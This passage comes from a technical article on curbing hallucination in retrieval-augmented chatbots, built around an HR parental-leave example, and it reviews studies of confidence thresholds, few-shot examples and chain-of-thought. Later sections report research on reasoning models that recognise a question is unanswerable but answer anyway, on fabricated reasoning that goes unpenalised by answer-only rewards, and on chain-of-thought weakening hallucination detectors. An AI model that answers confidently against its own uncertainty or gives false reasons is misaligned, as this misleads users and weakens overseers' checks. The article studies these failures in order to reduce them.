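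All four prompts already told GPT-4 to include only what the transcript mentioned and to write "[NOT MENTIONED]" where it had nothing, so this result isn't evidence for grounding instructions. The later prompts mainly added detailed rules about content, such as recording important negatives ("no fever") and preserving quantities. The later free-text prompt also had a new template, with an "unknown" status for medical problems. It dropped a warning that every decision was a matter of life and death, so the better result evidently didn't require that warning.

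Asgari and colleagues aimed to change one thing at a time, but these comparisons changed several, so we can't attribute the improvements to any single rule. The drop from four major hallucinations to one could also be chance. If the two prompts were equally good, five errors would split four to one or more unevenly about 37% of the time. The drops in omissions are much harder to explain by chance.

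### A confidence threshold

Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2025), in *Why Language Models Hallucinate*, argue that models guess partly because of how researchers grade them. Most benchmarks give one point for a right answer and nothing for either a wrong answer or "I don't know", so guessing can raise a model's score but can't lower it. Retrieval doesn't remove this incentive, because a guess can still score a point when the search doesn't produce a confident answer.

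They propose stating a confidence threshold, t, in the instructions for each test question. The model should answer only if it is more than t confident. A right answer earns 1 point, "I don't know" earns 0, and a wrong answer costs t/(1 − t) points. If the chance of being right is q, the expected score from answering is

**q − (1 − q) · t/(1 − t) = (q − t)/(1 − t)**

This is above zero only when q is greater than t. At t = 0.75, a wrong answer costs 0.75/0.25 = 3 points. (The paper prints 2, but its own formula gives 3.)

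| Chance of being right | Expected score from answering at t = 0.75 |
|---|---|
| 90% | 0.90 − 0.10 × 3 = 0.60 |
| 75% | 0.75 − 0.25 × 3 = 0 |
| 60% | 0.60 − 0.40 × 3 = −0.60 |

The penalty is 1 point at t = 0.5 and 9 points at t = 0.9. A builder can also choose t based on the harm a wrong answer does. If one wrong answer about leave cancels the benefit of k right ones, the matching threshold is k/(k + 1), so k = 4 gives t = 0.8.

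Kalai and colleagues designed this sentence for benchmarks, where a grader actually deducts the points. In a deployed chatbot nobody deducts points, so the sentence is only an instruction. The instruction helps if the model can estimate its own chance of being right well enough to be useful, and acts on that estimate.

Kumaran and colleagues tested this on 1,000 SimpleQA questions converted to multiple choice, again without retrieval. They first measured how confident GPT-4o, Gemma 3 27B and two other models were when they had to answer. Then they told the models to abstain below a stated confidence and varied the threshold. The models used their confidence to decide whether to abstain. In a separate experiment, the researchers directly altered Gemma's internal activity. Boosting the signal for high confidence made the model abstain less often, and suppressing it made the model abstain more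 often.

How well models followed the threshold instruction depended heavily on its wording, however. The instruction that worked for GPT-4o barely affected Gemma, which abstained on fewer than 5% of questions until the threshold reached 80%. At a threshold of 100%, where a model should hardly ever answer, only 13 of 20 paraphrases raised the abstention rate above 80%. A builder who copies a threshold instruction from another application should at least check that abstentions rise when the threshold does.

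Training can make a model respond more to the confidence threshold stated in the prompt. In an earlier attempt to train models on many thresholds, hallucination rates stayed about the same whatever threshold the prompt gave. He, He and colleagues (2026), in *Reinforcement Learning Done Right for Explicit Confidence Targets*, traced this failure to the way the training method adjusts scores. It samples several responses to a question, scores them, subtracts the average and divides by the spread of the scores. Suppose six of eight responses are right and two are wrong. The wrong ones lose 1 point each at t = 0.5 and 9 points each at t = 0.9. After the division, a right answer counts +0.58 and a wrong one −1.73 in both cases, so the larger penalty has no effect. He and colleagues removed the division and scaled down the rewards at high thresholds to stop a few huge penalties from dominating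 the training. Their model then abstained more as the stated threshold rose.

Builders can also keep the threshold out of the prompt. In *Mitigating LLM Hallucination via Behaviorally Calibrated Reinforcement Learning* (2025), the model gives a confidence score with each answer, and the answer is withheld if the score is below a threshold t. The builder can then change t without editing the prompt, and the cutoff always applies. But with either approach, a wrong answer still gets through if the model is 95% confident in it.

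### Fewer wrong answers, or just fewer answers?

Even if strict instructions reduce errors only by making the model refuse, replacing a wrong answer with a refusal is an improvement, because an employee who gets no answer can ask HR. But strict instructions can also make the model refuse questions it would have answered correctly, so a test has to count right answers as well as wrong ones.

The results from He and colleagues allow this. They tested a small Qwen model on eight benchmarks in mathematics, science and factual knowledge. Raising the target in the prompt from 0.1 to 0.9 raised abstention from about 19% to 49%, and accuracy on the answered questions from about 68% to 81%. That works out roughly as follows, per 100 questions:

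| Target in the prompt | Right | Wrong | Declined |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 55 | 26 | 19 |
| 0.9 | 41 | 10 | 49 |

The 30 extra refusals replaced about 16 wrong answers and 14 right ones. Refusing 30 of the answered questions at random would have removed about 10 wrong answers and 20 right ones, so the model chose somewhat better than chance. The trade is worthwhile if a wrong answer does at least as much harm as a right answer does good, which is surely true of leave entitlements. The model also reached only 81%, well short of its 90% target.

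These figures come from a specially trained model without retrieval. The three comparison models, trained by other methods, hardly changed their behavior when the target changed, and the sentence neither reduced their errors nor made them refuse more often.

In the clinical notes, there was mostly no trade-off between hallucinations and omissions. Both fell in each of the two rounds of rewriting, probably because the new rules specified what belonged in a note instead of just instructing GPT-4 to be careful. In one comparison, however, the later free-text prompt produced fewer omissions than the team's original baseline prompt but slightly more hallucinations, most of them minor.

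In a RAG application, whether a stricter prompt is worth using depends on which questions it makes the model refuse. Take the earlier example, in which 80% of questions have sufficient context, with error rates of 5% for those and 50% for the rest. Suppose a stricter prompt cuts the 50% to 20% but also makes the model refuse 3% of the questions with sufficient context that it used to get right. Wrong answers fall from 14 to 8 per 100 questions, but the model also loses about two right answers, plus any correct guesses from memory that it no longer makes. If the new refusals were mainly on questions with sufficient context, the prompt would not be worth using. Counting refusals separately for the two groups shows where the new refusals are.

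### The same question in other words

The employee's question is part of the prompt too, and the builder doesn't control how she words it. In *Rethinking Hallucinations*, Ganesh, Shokri and Farnadi (2026) studied how individual answers are affected by prompt changes that shouldn't matter. They call it prompt multiplicity when different versions of a prompt get about the same overall accuracy but give different answers to particular questions.

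Their main measure, ambiguity, is the share of questions for which at least two versions of the prompt produce different answers. They tested 16 open-weight models on eight multiple-choice benchmarks. These are the results for two of the models on three benchmarks, in percent:

| Benchmark | What changed | Llama 2 13B Chat: accuracy | Ambiguity | Llama 3 8B Instruct: accuracy | Ambiguity |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
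| TruthfulQA (common misconceptions) | Order of six worked examples, 50 versions | 33.0 | 21.8 | 39.3 | 17.1 |
| Wiki-FACTOR (facts from Wikipedia) | Wording, 10 paraphrases | 50.3 | 47.1 | 48.4 | 42.3 |
| Med-HALT (medical exam questions) | Order of the options, 20 versions | 34.8 | 60.5 | 34.6 | 31.0 |

On Med-HALT, the two models have almost the same accuracy, and the standard deviation across versions was at most half a point for each. Yet Llama 2 changed its answer on twice as many questions as the other model. Reporting only accuracy would have hidden this difference. The rows aren't comparable, because an answer has more chances to change across 50 versions than across 10, and only the Wiki-FACTOR row involves rewording.

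Ganesh and colleagues then sorted answers by self-consistency, the chance that two randomly chosen versions of the prompt give the same answer. They called answers above 0.8 consistently right or consistently wrong, and answers below 0.8 random, even if the standard prompt got them right. Most errors on TruthfulQA were consistent. For instance, Llama 3 8B Instruct kept naming Rosa Parks as the first person to refuse to give up her bus seat during the civil rights movement, when the answer was Claudette Colvin. Errors on Med-HALT were more often random. When asked for the minimum number of lobes needed to form a permanent tooth, the same model chose one, two, three or four, depending on the version of the prompt.

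A confidence threshold can catch low-confidence answers, but a misconception that the model repeats under every wording will probably come with high confidence. Ganesh and colleagues tested four methods of detecting hallucinations from a model's own outputs or internal states, and the scores tracked consistency more reliably than correctness. Their conclusion that the methods detect consistency, not correctness, is a bit too strong, because three of the four scores differed significantly between right and wrong answers on Med-HALT, though none did on TruthfulQA.

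Their last experiment added retrieval, using BM25 to search Wikipedia. They tested it on Wiki-FACTOR and on FEVER, a set of claims to verify, and paraphrased each question ten ways. Retrieval reduced hallucination by making many more answers consistently right. But more of the remaining errors changed from consistent to random than from random to consistent, because different paraphrases often retrieved different documents.

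One Wiki-FACTOR question concerned a bar owner named Tarracino. Without retrieval, the model mostly chose an answer saying that he retired in 1992, when the right year was 1989, and its self-consistency was 0.82. With retrieval, some paraphrases found a document with the right year and the model changed its answer, but the others missed it and the model kept its old one. Self-consistency fell to 0.45. These scores fit eleven versions of the question, presumably the original and its ten paraphrases. If ten of the eleven answers agree, 45 of the 55 pairs match, or 0.82, and if the answers split six to five, 25 pairs match, or 0.45. In another case, the model was mostly right without retrieval, but the question gave so little context that its paraphrases brought back unrelated documents, and the model began to choose wrong answers.

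For Llama 3 8B Instruct on Wiki-FACTOR, rewording the prompt changed the retrieved documents for 27% of the questions the model consistently answered correctly, 45% of those it consistently answered wrongly and 73% of those it answered inconsistently. These figures support well the explanation that changes in the retrieved documents make answers unstable. On FEVER, the figures were similar across the three groups (88%, 90% and 93%), so changes in the documents explain much less about which answers became unstable.

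The models in this study are old and small by current standards, and it used multiple-choice questions, which people rarely give a chatbot. The researchers didn't check that the paraphrases kept the original meaning. BM25 may exaggerate the problem because it matches exact words, which a paraphrase changes. Dense search should be less sensitive. Builders can measure the effect in their own application by logging which chunks each wording retrieves. If "How long is parental leave?" and "How many weeks off do I get for a new baby?" get different answers from different chunks, the search needs improvement. If the answers differ but the chunks are the same, the inconsistency comes from the model or the template.

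## Do few-shot examples help?

Few-shot examples reliably change the form of an answer, but it is largely unknown whether they reduce hallucination in a RAG application. No published study seems to have tested this directly by keeping the passages fixed, varying the number and kind of examples, and counting the unsupported claims. The available evidence comes from tests that measured something close to hallucination, or that changed the passages along with the examples.

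### What an example can teach

A worked example shows the model things that are tedious to describe, such as how long an answer should be, where the citation goes and what a refusal looks like. It can't supply a fact that the search missed, so it can't raise s in the error formula. If the rule on splitting leave isn't in the prompt, even perfect example answers about parking won't provide it.

Here is a set for the leave chatbot, to go before the real passages and question:

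```
These examples show how to answer. They come from another company's
handbook, so never use their facts in your own answer.

Example 1
Passage 1: A parking permit costs 41 crowns a month.
Passage 2: Visitors park on level 2.
Question: How much is a parking permit?
Answer: A permit costs 41 crowns a month (passage 1).

Example 2
Passage 1: Staff may borrow a monitor after 70 days' service.
Passage 2: The IT desk lends out monitors on Tuesdays.
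Question: I started 23 days ago. Can I borrow a monitor, and on which day?
Answer: You can't borrow one yet, because you need 70 days' service (passage 1). After that, you can collect one on a Tuesday (passage 2).

Example 3
Passage 1: The gym opens at 6:15.
Passage 2: Gym members must bring a towel.
Question: How much does gym membership cost?
Answer: I could not find this in the handbook.
```

The first example sets the length and citation style, and leaves out a passage that the question doesn't need. The second has a two-part question and compares a rule with the employee's circumstances. The third shows a refusal in the exact words that the software counts. Its passages are about the gym but don't give the price. If they had been about parking, the example would have shown only the easy case of refusing when the search fails completely.

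The model may copy content from an example into a real answer, so these examples use another company's rules and odd values. If "41 crowns" turns up in a reply about the real car park, ordinary software can catch it. A detail copied from a realistic example, such as 14 weeks of parental leave, would be much harder to catch.

A model shown only answerable questions may also learn to answer everything. The third example is meant to prevent this, but it could make the model refuse too often. One example in three is a refusal, whereas only one question in five lacked sufficient context in the earlier worked case. It isn't clear whether models learn to refuse at the rate shown in the examples.

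Examples also lengthen every prompt: three examples with three 500-token chunks each would add 4,500 tokens. Providers cache the start of a prompt, so caching cuts the cost if the examples come first and never change. Ganesh and colleagues shuffled the examples and found that their order can matter too.

### Examples in place of passages

Li, Stenzel and colleagues (2025), in *Enhancing Retrieval-Augmented Generation*, changed nine parts of a RAG system, one at a time. Their baseline gave Mistral's 7-billion-parameter Instruct model two 64-token chunks from a collection of 999 Wikipedia articles. They tested it on the 817 questions of TruthfulQA and on 1,824 questions from MMLU, a set of exam questions in 57 subjects.

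In the experiment with examples, the system found the most similar other question in the same test set and put it in the prompt with a correct answer. In the contrastive version, it also added an incorrect answer, labeled as incorrect. These examples replaced the Wikipedia passages.

The main scores compare the wording of an answer with a reference answer. One of them, ROUGE-L, runs from 0 to 100 and rewards long sequences of shared words. The baseline scored 23.9 on TruthfulQA and 8.9 on MMLU. This is how many points the best version of each change added:

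| Change | TruthfulQA | MMLU |
|---|---|---|
| Examples with right and wrong answers | +3.9 | +16.0 |
| Examples with right answers only | +2.3 | +13.1 |
| A 45-billion-parameter model | +1.8 | +0.5 |
| Selected sentences instead of whole chunks | +1.7 | +0.3 |
| More articles or more retrieved chunks | +0.8 | +0.2 |
| Different chunk size (48 to 192 tokens) | +0.6 | +0.1 |
| Query expansion | +0.2 | 0.0 |
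| Different wording of the prompt | +0.1 | +0.1 |
| Some passages in French or German | −0.7 | 0.0 |
| Fresh searches while the model writes | −0.6 | −0.1 |

Contrastive examples clearly worked best, but most of the improvement on MMLU came from examples that showed only right answers. ROUGE-L is also a poor measure of hallucination. If the reference is "You can take 16 weeks of leave", the false answer "You can take 12 weeks of leave" scores 86 and the correct answer "Sixteen weeks" scores 22. A model shown a reference answer to a similar question will probably imitate its style, which raises the score whether or not the answer is true. The study's other two similarity measures have the same weakness.

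Only FActScore, the estimated share of an answer's facts that are true, is directly relevant to hallucination. GPT-3.5-turbo, now a very old model, checked the facts. With one contrastive example, the score rose from 53.9 to 57.0 on TruthfulQA and from 63.7 to 74.4 on MMLU, the best result on both. Li and colleagues didn't calculate FActScore for prompts whose examples had no wrong answers, so we can't tell whether the contrast helped make the answers more factual.

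The model without retrieval scored 64.6 on MMLU, slightly above the baseline with Wikipedia passages, although the paper says it consistently did worse. The passages evidently weren't much use for exam questions, so that baseline was easy to beat.

The design favors the few-shot examples in two ways. The examples came from the test set, so one based on a neighboring question could reveal part of the answer. Several of the sample answers also break off mid-sentence, probably because of a length limit, so an example that taught the model to answer more directly would improve its score just by helping it answer before the cutoff.

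This method is closest to searching a list of questions that HR has already answered. That could work well for a leave chatbot, but the old answers would go out of date when the policies change. The study doesn't show the effect of adding examples to a prompt that already contains good passages.

### Fixed or retrieved examples

A builder can put the same examples in every prompt or retrieve the most similar ones for each question. *Query Suggestion for Retrieval-Augmented Generation via Dynamic In-Context Learning* (Spaeh, Chen and colleagues, 2026) compares the two for a system that suggests a different question when it can't answer the user's. It uses logs from three company assistants that handle invoices and orders, with at least 2,000 questions for each.

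Their method first replaces specific values with labels, so "September 2021" becomes "[timespan]". It then retrieves up to five similar questions that the assistant had answered and up to five that it couldn't, each with an explanation. Because a hallucinated answer could put a question in the wrong group, the method takes an approximate majority vote among near-identical questions.

Retrieved examples led to more answerable suggestions than fixed examples did on all three assistants, and on one of them about 500 past questions were enough to get most of the benefit. The study measured whether the suggested questions were answerable, with GPT-4o as the judge, so it doesn't show whether the assistants hallucinated less. But a better suggestion gives the user another question to try after a refusal.

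In *Evaluating Aviation Safety Knowledge Extraction with SmolLM2*, Nanyonga, Yilmaz and colleagues (2026) studied a task closer to answering from documents. A small model, SmolLM2-1.7B, listed the events, hazards, human factors and other elements in each of 300 US accident reports, with supporting quotations copied word for word. They gave the model no examples, one example, the same four examples every time, or the four most similar from a pool of twelve. The examples were annotated reports of other accidents, so they contained no evidence about the accident being analyzed.

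| Percentage of | No examples | One | Same four | Most similar four |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Listed items that matched the experts' list | 14.8 | 51.5 | 55.2 | 55.7 |
| Experts' items that the model found | 2.1 | 21.9 | 22.1 | 22.7 |
| Quotations that were word for word | No quotations | 51.8 | 54.0 | 59.4 |
| Outputs that met every format rule | 9.7 | 53.3 | 42.7 | 33.3 |

The first example made by far the biggest difference. Much of the improvement was in format, as the number of outputs that software could read rose from 71 to 256 out of 300. The average number of correct items per readable output also rose, from about 1.1 to 3.2. The share of listed items without a match fell from 85% to 49%. This is the closest measure here to a hallucination rate, although an item could also fail to match because the model put it in the wrong category.

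Retrieving the examples did not clearly improve accuracy over using four fixed examples. On a score that combines the first two rows of the table, the difference was 0.75 points, with a 95% interval from −0.92 to 2.40. Retrieval produced more verbatim quotations but fewer outputs in the right format.

A larger model, Qwen3-8B, behaved differently on a subset of 35 reports. It quoted verbatim 78.9% of the time without examples and 70.4–75.5% of the time with them, though the difference could be chance in so small a sample. Examples mainly improved its format compliance, which rose from 34% without examples to 86% with retrieved ones.

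Retrieved examples may help most when they contain information the model lacks, which would explain these results. Spaeh and colleagues' examples showed what each assistant could answer, and Li and colleagues' examples included answers to related questions. The retrieved accident reports could only show the method, and four fixed examples did that about as well.

The aviation study also has the best evidence that a model copies an example's omissions. Its single fixed example contained no human, technical or environmental factors. With no examples, SmolLM2 found 23 of the 760 such factors in the 300 reports, even though most of its output was unreadable, but it found only one when given the fixed example. Nanyonga and colleagues didn't vary the examples' coverage deliberately, so they can't identify it as the cause. But if a model treats a blank category in an example as a pattern to follow,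 examples without refusals could plausibly make it refuse less.

### Do examples harm reasoning models?

The warning that examples can harm reasoning models comes from *DeepSeek-R1* (2025), the Chinese lab DeepSeek's report on its first widely used reasoning model. It states that few-shot prompting "consistently degrades" the model's performance and recommends describing the problem and the output format instead. It gives no figures with the warning.

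*From Harm to Help* (Wang, Liang and colleagues, 2025) tested whether better examples would solve the problem. Five open-weight reasoning models were given the most similar worked solutions from a collection of 114,000. Accuracy fell for every model on both benchmarks, with either one or three examples. On AIME 2025, a mathematics competition, one example lowered accuracy by roughly 6–16% and three lowered it by up to 35%. These figures are rough because AIME has only 30 problems. On GPQA Diamond, a set of hard science questions, accuracy fell by 1–5% with one example and 4–8% with three.

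Wang and colleagues blame copying from the example and failing to adapt its method. One problem required that nobody sit between two other people. The worked example had listed forbidden pairs of neighbors, and the model wrongly banned all adjacent seats. A leave chatbot could make the same kind of mistake by applying the 70-day rule for monitors to parental leave. Another of their illustrations is less convincing. They treat the model's conclusion that two groups of digits both sum to 18 as a copied error, but equal sums do satisfy the problem's test for divisibility by 11.

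Removing the examples after the model finished reasoning, but before it wrote its answer, recovered some of the lost accuracy. This still did no better than leaving them out from the start.

Few-shot examples can harm both reasoning and non-reasoning models. In *Absurd World* (2026), a test that changes the rules of everyday situations, examples lowered DeepSeek-R1's accuracy from 100% to 88–98%, depending on the rules. Under one set of rules, they lowered the accuracy of Claude 3.5 Haiku, which isn't a reasoning model, from 89% to 67%. But examples can also help reasoning models. In *Explainable Sentiment Analysis with DeepSeek-R1* (2025), thirty examples raised the model's accuracy in predicting the star ratings of Amazon reviews from 76.8% to 91.3%.

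The type of task may explain much of this. The line between one reviewer's four-star and five-star ratings is a convention, which examples can show but a model can't easily work out by reasoning. A capable model already has a method for solving a mathematics problem, and an example can interfere with it. Similarly, in *DeepSEA* (2026), a benchmark for Southeast Asian languages, three examples made models worse at mathematical and scientific reasoning but made most of them better at question answering and summarization. The researchers suspect that the reasoning examples hurt performance because they showed only final answers, which discouraged the models from working through the steps.

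A RAG chatbot's work is more like the question-answering and summarization tasks than competition mathematics, so the mathematics results are a weak reason to leave examples out of its prompt. But none of these tests counted unsupported claims, and examples can raise accuracy simply by getting the model to answer in the expected form.

Model developers currently give different advice on few-shot examples. Anthropic's *Prompting best practices*, which covers models up to Claude Fable 5.2, recommends a few relevant, varied examples and says that examples work with the models' built-in thinking. OpenAI's *Reasoning best practices*, written for the older o3 and o4-mini, suggests trying a prompt without examples first and adding some only if needed. It also warns that results can be poor when examples don't match the instructions. OpenAI's *Using GPT-6.2* relies on written instructions and has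 no advice on examples.

Starting the leave chatbot without examples has no downside and shows which faults remain despite the instructions. If the chatbot keeps inventing prices when the passages mention the gym but give no prices, the first example to add is the one with the unanswerable question.

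## Does step-by-step reasoning reduce errors?

Reasoning usually reduces errors when the model has the evidence and needs to work out an answer from it. When the evidence is missing or contradictory, extra reasoning often makes no difference, and some reasoning training also makes models less likely to abstain.

"Step-by-step reasoning" can mean three things:

- A chain-of-thought instruction asks an ordinary model to write out its reasoning first. Wang, Yu and colleagues (2025), in *A Comprehensive Survey on Trustworthiness in Reasoning with Large Language Models*, describe two versions: adding "Let's think step by step" to the prompt, or including worked examples that show the reasoning.
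- A reasoning model writes chain-of-thought unprompted because its developer trained it to, often by rewarding correct final answers to problems that software can check.
- In structured reasoning over passages, the application sets the steps. The model might write a note on what each passage establishes before answering, or draft an answer and then check each claim in it against the passages.

Most of the experiments below test an instruction or a reasoning model.

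Suppose the employee with ten months' service asks, "My baby is due in six weeks. Can I start my leave on the due date?" Passage 1 says that she qualifies, but passage 2 requires eight weeks' notice, so the answer is no unless she has already given notice. A model that writes out both rules is less likely to answer from the first alone. Writing notes on each passage can also show that the answer is missing. If she asks about splitting her leave and no note mentions this, the model has a reason to abstain.

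But each extra step can also introduce a claim that isn't in the retrieved documents. The model might write a step, drawn from its training data, saying that employers often require employees to take parental leave within a year of the birth, and then present that as company policy in its answer.

Step-by-step reasoning can also lead a model to reinterpret a question instead of rejecting its false premise. Pham and colleagues asked o4-mini, an older reasoning model, to name the only female artist to top Spotify's list of most-streamed artists every year from 2020 to 2022, though no woman had done so. The model identified that men had topped the list, but it interpreted the question as referring to a separate ranking of women and answered Taylor Swift.

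### DeepSeek-R1 and its unsupported additions

The best-known evidence against reasoning models comes from early 2025. Vectara's *DeepSeek-R1 hallucinates more than DeepSeek-V3* compared DeepSeek's reasoning model with its ordinary predecessor on summarizing articles. HHEM, Vectara's own classifier, flagged 14.3% of R1's summaries and 3.9% of V3's. Vectara also scored the summaries with pairs of LLM judges, and did the same for OpenAI's o1, a reasoning model, and GPT-4o, an ordinary one. These are the hallucination rates in percent:

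| Judge | DeepSeek-R1 | DeepSeek-V3 | o1 | GPT-4o |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| HHEM | 14.3 | 3.9 | 2.4 | 1.5 |
| GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 4.4 | 3.0 | 1.0 | 1.5 |
| GPT-4o and Gemini 1.5 Pro | 3.1 | 2.0 | 0.9 | 1.4 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet and Gemini 1.5 Pro | 3.9 | 2.7 | 1.4 | 1.9 |

R1 did worse than V3 with every judge, by more than 10 points with HHEM but only 1.1 to 1.4 points with the LLM judges. For OpenAI's models, which one looks better depends on the judge.

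Vectara's follow-up post, *Why does Deepseek-R1 hallucinate so much?*, tested whether R1's reasoning caused its hallucinations. V3's hallucination rate was 3.9% without either change, 3.3% when it wrote the summary from R1's reasoning, and 1.5% when it was told to think step by step. So R1's reasoning didn't make V3 less faithful, and asking V3 to reason cut its hallucination rate by more than half. Vectara guesses that the cause is more likely something in how DeepSeek trained R1.

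Vectara then took 50 pairs of summaries on which HHEM had flagged one model and passed the other, and had five people check them. They sorted hallucinations into "benign" ones, which world knowledge or common sense supports, and the rest:

| Summaries out of 50 | DeepSeek-R1 | DeepSeek-V3 |
|---|---|---|
| Any hallucination | 46 | 19 |
| Benign only | 33 | 7 |
| Not benign | 13 | 12 |

R1 called a television show "South Korean" and a warehouse full of plants a "cannabis" operation. Both descriptions were true, but neither was in the article. R1 was far worse than V3 if hallucination means any claim that the source doesn't support, but this sample shows almost no difference between them if it means a factual error. The sample can't show how often either model hallucinates in ordinary summaries, because Vectara chose only pairs of summaries that its own classifier had rated differently.

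Judges seem to disagree partly because they treat benign additions differently, meaning statements that are true but not supported by the source. An LLM judge with a simple prompt agreed with the human annotators on only 14% of R1's summaries, apparently because it let these additions pass. Telling the judge to go through the summary sentence by sentence raised agreement to 78%. Vectara sells HHEM, which scored 88%, but builders can check whether any judge flags such additions by giving it answers that contain them.

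The stricter definition is right for the leave chatbot because a parental leave rule, unlike "South Korean," may be true at most companies but false at this one.

More recent scores don't settle whether reasoning models are less faithful. Several leading reasoning models did much worse than a lightweight model on Vectara's harder dataset, but they differ from it in much more than reasoning. Reasoning models also differ widely from each other, as GPT-5 Thinking and o3 did in real ChatGPT conversations. In HalluHard, extra thinking helped one model but not another on legal questions.

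*Towards a Mechanistic Understanding of Large Reasoning Models* (Hu, Gu and colleagues, 2026) surveys the research on this question and reports conflicting results. One study found that supervised training followed by reinforcement learning reduced hallucination, while using only one of the two increased it. Another found that reinforcement learning often increased hallucination even after supervised training. Knowing that a model is a reasoning model is therefore not enough to predict its error rate.

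### More thinking about conflicting results

A model that reasons for longer ought to be better at working out which of several conflicting sources to trust. To test this, Pham and colleagues ran OpenAI's reasoning models at three levels of effort on the 111 hardest questions in SealQA. These are the percentages of correct answers:

| Model | Low effort | Medium | High |
|---|---|---|---|
| o3-mini | 1.8 | 2.7 | 1.8 |
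| o4-mini | 6.3 | 5.4 | 4.5 |
| o3 | 11.7 | 17.1 | 14.4 |

Pham and colleagues conclude that more computation does not reliably improve accuracy and often lowers it. The data support the first claim much better than the second. o4-mini's apparent decline is from seven correct answers to six to five, out of 111 questions. They suggest that long reasoning amplifies misleading material from the search results, which is plausible, but these numbers can't show it.

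The evidence of harm is clearer for DeepSeek-R1. On a broader set of 254 questions, its accuracy fell from 22.4% without search to 11.0% when the researchers pasted Google results into the prompt. The loss was concentrated in questions it could answer from memory. Accuracy fell from 32.9% to 15.2% on questions whose answers never change, but rose from zero to 5.4% on questions about 2025. R1 seems to have abandoned correct answers when it read bad results. Some of the loss may come from R1 declining to answer, which it did more often than o3 or GPT-4.1.

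Pham and colleagues found that pasted search results also made o3-mini less accurate, but this didn't happen with every reasoning model. With the same kind of prompt, Qwen3-235B's accuracy rose from 4.3% to 11.4%, and a later version of R1 lost only about 4 points. GPT-5's accuracy rose from 37.8% to 63.8% with ChatGPT's built-in search, though they tested it after publishing the questions and can't rule out that it had seen them. They attribute much of the advantage of built-in search to training in how to search. A developer who pastes search results into a prompt therefore can't assume that a reasoning model will tell good results from bad ones.

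### Reasoning when there is no answer

If the handbook has no rule on splitting leave, the model should say so. *AbstentionBench* (Kirichenko, Ibrahim and colleagues, 2025) tests this kind of judgment with 20 datasets and more than 35,000 unanswerable questions. Some have no known answer, some rest on a false premise, and others lack a necessary detail. For example, one question asks how much medicine to give a dog when the prescription is per kilogram, but omits the dog's weight.

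One study compared two open-weight reasoning models with the ordinary models they were built from, so that differences in size and original training data wouldn't affect the result. Reasoning training reduced abstention on unanswerable questions by 24% on average, even in mathematics and science, the subjects at which these models are best. In one test, the researchers deleted the information from mathematics problems and left only the final question. The reasoning models often invented the missing numbers and solved the problem anyway.

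When researchers raised one model's reasoning limit from 512 to 4,096 tokens, its accuracy on answerable questions rose, but its abstention rate on unanswerable ones stayed flat or fell, depending on the dataset. Results for o1 were mixed.

The models often noticed the problem but gave a definite answer anyway, expressing more uncertainty in their reasoning than in their final answers. *Answering the Unanswerable Is to Err Knowingly* (2025) likewise reports that reasoning models internally recognize when a question can't be solved but fail to abstain. Hu and colleagues describe models that spot a missing premise early and then speculate at length about what the user meant.

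The probable reason is that training rewards only correct answers, so a model gains nothing by saying "I don't know". Kalai and colleagues blame the same incentive for guessing in general. Kirichenko and colleagues found some direct support for this in Tülu 3, a model whose developers released a copy after each stage of training. Abstention generally improved over the first two stages, then fell after reinforcement learning on tasks with checkable answers.

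All of these models are old, and the abstentions were scored by an 8-billion-parameter judge with 88% accuracy. Developers can also train models to abstain, so a current reasoning model may not have this fault. A system prompt describing when to abstain is an easy partial remedy. It increased abstention in both kinds of model without significantly increasing needless refusals. The abstention instruction therefore matters more when the builder of a RAG application switches to a reasoning model.

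### Invented quotations and invented reasons

Asking a model to quote its evidence can structure its reasoning, but this works only if the quotations are real. In *SEER*, Sampath, Aran and Mower Provost (2025) had 14 open-weight models extract the exact words that express emotion from a sentence or a five-sentence passage. They counted a quotation as hallucinated if it didn't appear in the text, ignoring capitals and punctuation. The three worst models hallucinated 12% to 16% of their quotations from single sentences. Sampath and colleagues report that chain-of-thought had "minimal impact" on this rate, but they don't give the figures with and without it.

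Chain-of-thought did affect which words the models chose. For single sentences, it improved the match with human annotations for only three of the 14 models, and roughly halved the smallest model's score. For five-sentence passages, it improved the match for six. Sampath and colleagues suggest that reasoning helps more in longer text, where finding the relevant part is harder. Copying the words accurately takes little reasoning.

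The reasoning itself may also contain fabricated claims. Chemistry is convenient for studying this because software can check claims about a molecule's structure exactly. In *Chemical Chain-of-Thought Functions as a Hallucination-Prone Molecular Scratchpad*, Li, Ren and colleagues (2026) looked for mentions of functional groups (small clusters of atoms, such as a carboxylic acid) in a model's reasoning. They called a claim fabricated if the group did not appear in the question, the model's answer or any reference answer.

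When a model called Chem-R had to identify molecules from descriptions, 41% of its responses were exactly right, but almost a third of those contained at least one fabrication. The fabrications mostly didn't affect the answer. In one comparison, replacing a correct claim in the reasoning with a false one made 5.1% of right answers wrong, while making the same change in the question made 41.3% wrong. Replacing all of the reasoning with reasoning about another molecule made about 30% wrong, so the model was using some of what it had written.

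The share of fabricated claims changed as follows over the course of training:

| Stage of training | Fabricated claims |
|---|---|
| Before chemistry training | 34.7% |
| After learning from worked examples | 22.1% |
| After rewards for correct answers | 22.6% |
| After rewards for correct answers with no fabricated claims in the reasoning | 4.3% |

Rewarding correct answers did not reduce fabrications in the model's reasoning, because a correct answer gets the same reward whether the reasons given for it are true or false. Withholding the reward when the reasoning contained a fabrication cut fabrications by about four-fifths. The reasoning stayed about as long, and the model did its tasks as well as before.

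The reduction was in fabrications within the reasoning, not in wrong answers. Li and colleagues also note that the model may have found a shortcut. It wrote the complete answer inside its reasoning more often than before (22% of the time, up from 14%), which would let it fit its claims to an answer it had already chosen.

A similar reward might work for RAG, with retrieved passages in place of molecules, but checking whether a passage supports a sentence is much less exact than checking for a group of atoms. In the meantime, builders who show users the model's reasoning should expect some of it to be false even when the answer is right.

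### Are the remaining errors harder to detect?

Some applications try to detect hallucinations from the model's own signals, such as the probability it assigned to its words. Cheng, Su and colleagues (2025) found in *Chain-of-Thought Prompting Obscures Hallucination Cues in Large Language Models* that reasoning can weaken these signals. When asked for Walter Matthau's first movie, one model gave a wrong answer but added that it relied on sources such as IMDb and Wikipedia. Its stated certainty rose from 0.2 without chain-of-thought to 1.0 with it.

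Chain-of-thought worsened hallucination detection in 440 of 768 combinations of model, dataset, prompt, scoring method and detector, a modest majority of 57%. Cheng and colleagues' counts only weakly support their claim that detectors which compare several answers to the same question hold up better. Detection worsened in 48 and 56 of 96 settings for two such detectors, but in only 41 for one based on the model's internal attention.

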